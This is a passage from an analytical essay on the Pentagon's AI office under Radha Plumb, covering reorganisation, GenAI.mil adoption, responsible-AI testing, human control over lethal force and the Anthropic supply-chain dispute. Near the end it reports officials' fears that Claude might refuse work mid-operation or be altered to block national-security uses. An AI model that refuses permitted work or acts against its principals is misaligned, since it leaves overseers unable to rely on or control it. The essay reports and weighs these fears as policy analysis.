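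Plumb objected within days. By then she was a senior fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab and a visiting fellow at Perry World House, both at the University of Pennsylvania. She has also held a post at IBM since leaving government. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), she and Michael Horowitz, the director of Perry World House and a former Pentagon official, argued that the military's main problem was now adopting AI tools rather than inventing them. They wrote that large organisations, including the Pentagon, ran impressive pilots but then failed to put the results into general use, and that whether the United States or China did better at adoption would decide the two countries' military competition in AI.

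On this view, moving the office into a research organisation was a mistake. Commanders would take the move as a sign that AI was still experimental and be less willing to depend on it. The office's policies and purchases would also have to go through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which had slowed adoption before. The office had been created as an equal of the research organisation so that it could rescue stalled prototypes.

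Plumb and Horowitz gave procurement as an example, saying AI could help draft a contract in hours instead of weeks. Without it, a department that was cutting its workforce might end up with too few people for the old methods and no tools for the new ones. They also cited CJADC2, where operators and engineers had worked directly with senior leaders. They said it took 18 months to reach a basic version, longer than the nine to 12 months Plumb had given in December 2024. The two figures may start from different dates, but the discrepancy makes CJADC2 weaker evidence of speed.

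Plumb and Horowitz also complained that the department's recent agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and similar firms left it "stuck in experimentation mode", although some uses of AI had already proved effective. The small initial payment to OpenAI partly supports this. But the agreements were only one or two months old, and prototype agreements were also central to Plumb's own Open DAGIR. OpenAI told DefenseScoop that its agreement could lead to a production contract. It was too early to call the agreements stuck, although the department's history justified their concern.

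When the move became public, officials promised that it would add no layers of review, which Plumb and Horowitz doubted in their article. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting principal deputy, made a stronger case for the move in May 2026. He said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that it had made AI more prominent and had freed the office to work faster, for instance by letting it concentrate on delivering software instead of maintaining a separate business office. Both had a stake in the question, since Plumb was defending the position of an office she had run and Mapes was defending his superiors' decision, though Mapes had nine months of experience with the new arrangement.

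### GenAI.mil and the adoption figures

The best evidence for Mapes's side is GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025, four months after the move, with Google's Gemini. All the military services adopted it as their preferred AI system. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added at the end of August 2026. Officials had planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but the company wanted its contract to bar mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed any lawful use and formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions illegal.

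James Mazol, a deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of Trump's second term. By September 2026, he said, 1.7 million of its three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it almost every day (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). His 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, because Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same number in July, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher one two days after Mazol spoke.

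On any of these figures, Plumb and Horowitz's prediction looks wrong for everyday chatbot use, because adoption did not slow after the move. This does not mean that the move sped it up. The office had signed contracts with the four companies while still reporting to the deputy secretary, and by July 2025 it was already giving commands access to language models through an Army system. The models also improved greatly, and the administration made AI a priority, so a chief who still reported to Feinberg might have done as well.

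User counts also don't measure what people achieved with the tools. GenAI.mil began as a service for sensitive but unclassified work, much of it planning documents, forms and administration. Plumb and Horowitz were at least as concerned with the use of AI in operations centres, for which Maven is better evidence. Harper also reported in September 2026 that more than 100,000 people used Maven. That suggests the military had not stopped taking AI seriously, but Maven was already spreading before the move.

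GenAI.mil did much of what Task Force Lima had recommended. It gave staff a secure alternative to public chatbots and relied on commercial models instead of government-built ones. Elliott had also wanted the cell to provide a general-purpose model that anyone in the department could query. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy lists GenAI.mil as one of seven "pace-setting projects", and Mapes did not mention the cell when he described them. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the office later set up a separate GenAI.mil Task Force to speed adoption. The task force's work with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps resembles the close work with users that Plumb had planned for the cell.

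The computing shortage that Task Force Lima described in 2024 persisted. Cameron Stanley, who by then headed the office, told the September conference that the lack of capacity scared him. He wanted the department to match the size of each model to its task, which would reduce running costs.

### A new name and an unclear structure

In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, without changing the technologies covered. Programmes and contracts would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Stanley said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", which, if true, would answer Plumb and Horowitz's complaint about the AI contracts.

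It is not clear whether the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell still exists. After September 2025 the office added the Department of War's new name to the cell's web page and still described the cell in the present tense, but this does not prove that anyone still works there. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the redesigned website lists only Stanley and Mapes, now the principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not describe the office's current structure or confirm who was running Maven.

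## Plumb's statements on responsible military AI, and how they have held up

As chief, Plumb usually presented responsible AI as a way to move faster. In the July 2024 interview with CSIS, she said her office should set "guidelines and guardrails" for generative AI so that units across the department could run their own experiments. She called this "responsible risk taking". She wanted people to feel uncomfortable and expected some experiments to fail, but her office would tell them which risks to avoid.

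This works well when failure does little harm, as when a chatbot drafts a poor memo, but when failure could kill someone, the limits matter much more than the willingness to experiment. Plumb did not list the limits in the interview, and Task Force Lima was still giving her its recommendations at the time.

### Turning principles into tests

The Pentagon already had five general principles for AI, which it adopted in February 2020:

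- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for what the system does.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the staff involved understand the technology and can audit its data and design.
- **Reliable:** the system has a well-defined use, and testers check that it is safe, secure and effective for that use throughout its life.
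- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

A Department of Defense summary confirms that weapons with AI must also follow these principles. But the principles are too general for an engineer to judge whether a particular model meets them. The Responsible AI toolkit is supposed to help with this. Its main assessment takes a project team through defining the use and its possible harms, setting requirements, testing, keeping records, and monitoring the system in service. Plumb told CSIS that the office not only wrote policy but also turned it into tools for checking specific applications.

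To see how a reliability check can work, suppose a maintenance unit wants a language model to answer questions from repair manuals. The unit first defines the use, including which aircraft the manuals cover and who will read the answers. It then sets a standard, say fewer than one wrong answer in a hundred. Testers ask the model questions whose answers they know. If the model's true error rate were 1 per cent, its chance of answering *n* questions in a row correctly would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 questions. So about 300 questions without a mistake would be good evidence that the model meets the standard. The evidence only covers questions like those in the test. If its developer updates the model, or mechanics start asking about a different aircraft, the unit has to test again.

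Generative AI is harder to test because a model may answer the same question differently each time and many tasks have no single right answer. The office released a generative AI version of the toolkit in December 2024. Plumb told reporters that month that the reliability needed would depend on the use, according to DefenseScoop. The security risks would vary too, since a leak of health records is a very different problem from a fault in an autonomous vehicle.

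### "Better brakes make faster trains"

At the briefing where she launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, Plumb said that responsible AI means asking whether models "perform the way you want them to perform" and avoid doing things you don't want. She applied the same idea to weapons, software and hardware. Commanders can put a tool into use sooner if they trust the tests.

Testers can measure whether a model meets this definition, but a model can meet it while doing something illegal or wrong that its users want. Software that identified everyone at a peaceful protest without a false match would pass a reliability test. Whether a strike is lawful also depends on circumstances that a software test can't settle in advance, such as how many civilians are nearby and how important the target is. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that greater reliance on AI reduces people to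 "data points on a screen", which could make soldiers less sensitive to killing, an effect that error rates wouldn't capture.

In Plumb's defence, other people in the Pentagon are responsible for the legal questions. Department policy requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Plumb also told CSIS that the toolkit should keep applications in line with the department's "values and principles", so her definition of responsibility was not always this narrow. Her December definition is reasonable for an office that tests software, but it leaves out too much to define responsible AI for the whole department.

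DefenseScoop reported that her reorganisation also put the office's work on AI assurance (testing systems and judging whether people can rely on them) inside the new cell. There is a good case for this, because testers who work with developers from the start, as Task Force Lima had recommended, can find faults while they are still cheap to fix. A separate team brought in at the end may not find them until the money is spent and users are waiting for the system.

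The problem is that the testers then answer to someone whose success depends on getting tools into use, so a tester who wants another month is asking the boss to miss a deadline. Plumb had a partial safeguard, since her office was working with the department's independent operational testers to make its test records useful for their assessments. But this only helps with systems that the independent testers review. Without published pilot results, it is hard to tell whether the arrangement made testing better or worse.

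### Humans "involved in the decision to employ force"

In January 2025, days before leaving office, Plumb told TechCrunch that AI was helping the military carry out the kill chain faster, so that commanders could respond in time to protect their forces. Futurism, a technology news site, called this a "mask-off moment". Plumb was describing the use of generative AI in planning, where it could help commanders play through scenarios, consider more ways to respond to a threat, and compare the trade-offs. She said the Pentagon did not buy or operate fully autonomous weapons, and that "we'll always have humans involved in the decision to employ force", for reasons of both reliability and ethics.

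The word "involved" can mean several things. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, says that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, sets out the revision with commentary in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The revision kept the phrase about human judgement, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to make it clearer.

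The directive is also less restrictive than many people think. It requires an extra review by senior officials for some systems but bans no particular type of weapon, as Lawfare explains. The deputy secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed autonomous weapons were prohibited.

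The Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar system (C-RAM), an automatic defence gun that shoots down incoming shells, shows why the difference matters. Its operators may have only seconds to react. A person using such a gun can approve the shot after the radar finds a shell, or switch on an automatic mode in which the gun selects and fires at incoming objects by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* uses C-RAM as an example of a weapon that fits several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on its mode.

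A human is involved in both cases, but in automatic mode the person decides to let the gun defend a certain place for a certain period, not whether to fire each shell. The Department of Defense's directive allows this without the senior review if the system is supervised, defends places such as bases and ships against sudden attacks, and fires at objects rather than people. Plumb's statement is therefore true if "involved" includes switching a weapon on and supervising it, but was already false when she made it if "involved" means approving every shot.

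Plumb came closest to explaining how people and machines should work together when she described the GIDE experiments, in which operators tried out software alongside engineers. This probably makes operators better at noticing when a tool is wrong, because they have seen it fail. But her description covers how people develop software, not how much time an officer will have to question its output during a war.

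Plumb also could not promise "always", because the directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without Congress. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a presidential memorandum had ordered the department to review and update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed no later than October, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the newest public version.

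Other changes point towards more autonomy. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relays a Western news report that the US military's revised targeting doctrine discusses a possible move to systems in which AI starts an action under human control. Under the current rules, humans start it. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its summary needs caution. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on the next steps in December. Congress may set firmer limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, although a panel's approval does not make them law.

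### Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

Having a person approve every strike may not be an effective safeguard. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has led safety audits of AI systems. She argues that keeping a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". A model may base its conclusion on thousands of data points, and a person can't check them all. She is especially worried about sentiment analysis, which tries to judge people's attitudes from what they write or post. Humans find this difficult too, so a reviewer has no clear right answer to compare with the model's.

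Task Force Lima found that language models could not explain their answers, which supports part of her argument. A reviewer who can't see why a model recommended something has to accept the recommendation, reject it, or redo the work, and redoing it takes away the speed that was the reason for using AI.

The 2026 war with Iran showed how fast AI-assisted targeting had become. Cameron Stanley, who by then ran the CDAO, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to help send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. That is about 21 targets an hour. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was genuine.

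That rate does not show that anyone had only three minutes to check a target, because many people work at once and planners may have studied some of the targets long before the war. If 50 teams had shared the work evenly, each would have had about two hours and 24 minutes per target, even without earlier preparation. The declaration, as Task & Purpose reported it, does not say how many reviewers there were or how many AI suggestions they rejected. A very low rejection rate might mean that the AI was accurate or that the reviewers were approving whatever it produced, and investigators would have to check a sample of the targets independently to tell which.

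The best reply to Khlaaf is that people working without AI also miss things. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his analysts often left a lot of information unused because there were too few of them. Some of that information might have shown that a target was wrong. A reviewer can also check a model's output without repeating all of its work. If software identifies a building as a missile store, an analyst can look at fresh images and see whether another source confirms it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it.

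This reply is convincing when the reviewer has good independent evidence and enough time to use it. It is much weaker for something like sentiment analysis, where such evidence may not exist. It also assumes that commanders will use some of the time AI saves to check targets, when they could use all of it to strike more. The directive offers little help here, because much of this software is not a weapon. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that neither law nor policy has properly dealt with the harm AI could cause civilians by generating targets or supporting decisions.

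### Speed and responsibility after Plumb

In August 2025 Plumb and Horowitz called the choice between adopting AI quickly and using it responsibly a "false dichotomy". They wrote that concerns about military AI sometimes delayed useful tools, and that people with these concerns misunderstood the Pentagon's existing safeguards. They said the Trump administration had embraced these safeguards, which included human oversight and rules on accountability.

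Plumb and Horowitz are probably right that good testing and fast adoption go together over several years, since soldiers will stop using a tool that keeps failing. In the short term, however, there is a trade-off because more testing delays a tool's first use. Plumb and Horowitz did not compare carefully tested tools with hurried ones, so the size of the long-term benefit is unknown.

Their description of the administration has held up less well. The directive stayed in force, and military leaders kept saying that humans would make the final decision to strike. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 treated speed and safety as a trade-off. It said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. The Nation (2026) criticised the memo for giving no real guidance on how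 to ensure that forces follow the laws of armed conflict.

The same memo required the department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. This led to the dispute with Anthropic over the company's bans on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted these limits in the July 2025 contract. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept all lawful uses within three days, and the company refused.

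The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, according to Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*. The Pentagon also had a practical worry, since Claude had until recently been the only AI model it allowed on classified systems. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military used Claude in the US raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, a question Anthropic called routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, feared that the model might refuse to work in the middle of the next operation, according to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*.

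Anthropic argues that a company can refuse to sell its product for certain purposes and that the government should not punish it for doing so. Its limits also address the gap in Plumb's definition of responsible AI. People could have good reasons to refuse to take part in mass surveillance even if it were reliable and parts of it were lawful. But a contract is a weak way to protect the public, since the military can turn to another supplier. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to "any lawful purposes" and negotiated safeguards that reportedly also cover domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rosen notes that the contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell how strong those safeguards are.

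In early March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove the model and meanwhile kept using it in the war with Iran. Michael's fear of depending on one supplier was a good reason to buy other models, but it is a weaker argument for the label, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract without applying one.

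The courts have disagreed about the supply chain risk label. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), though her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different procurement law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

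By then the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude and expected to finish by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because the court had overturned three major pro-executive decisions since 2018.
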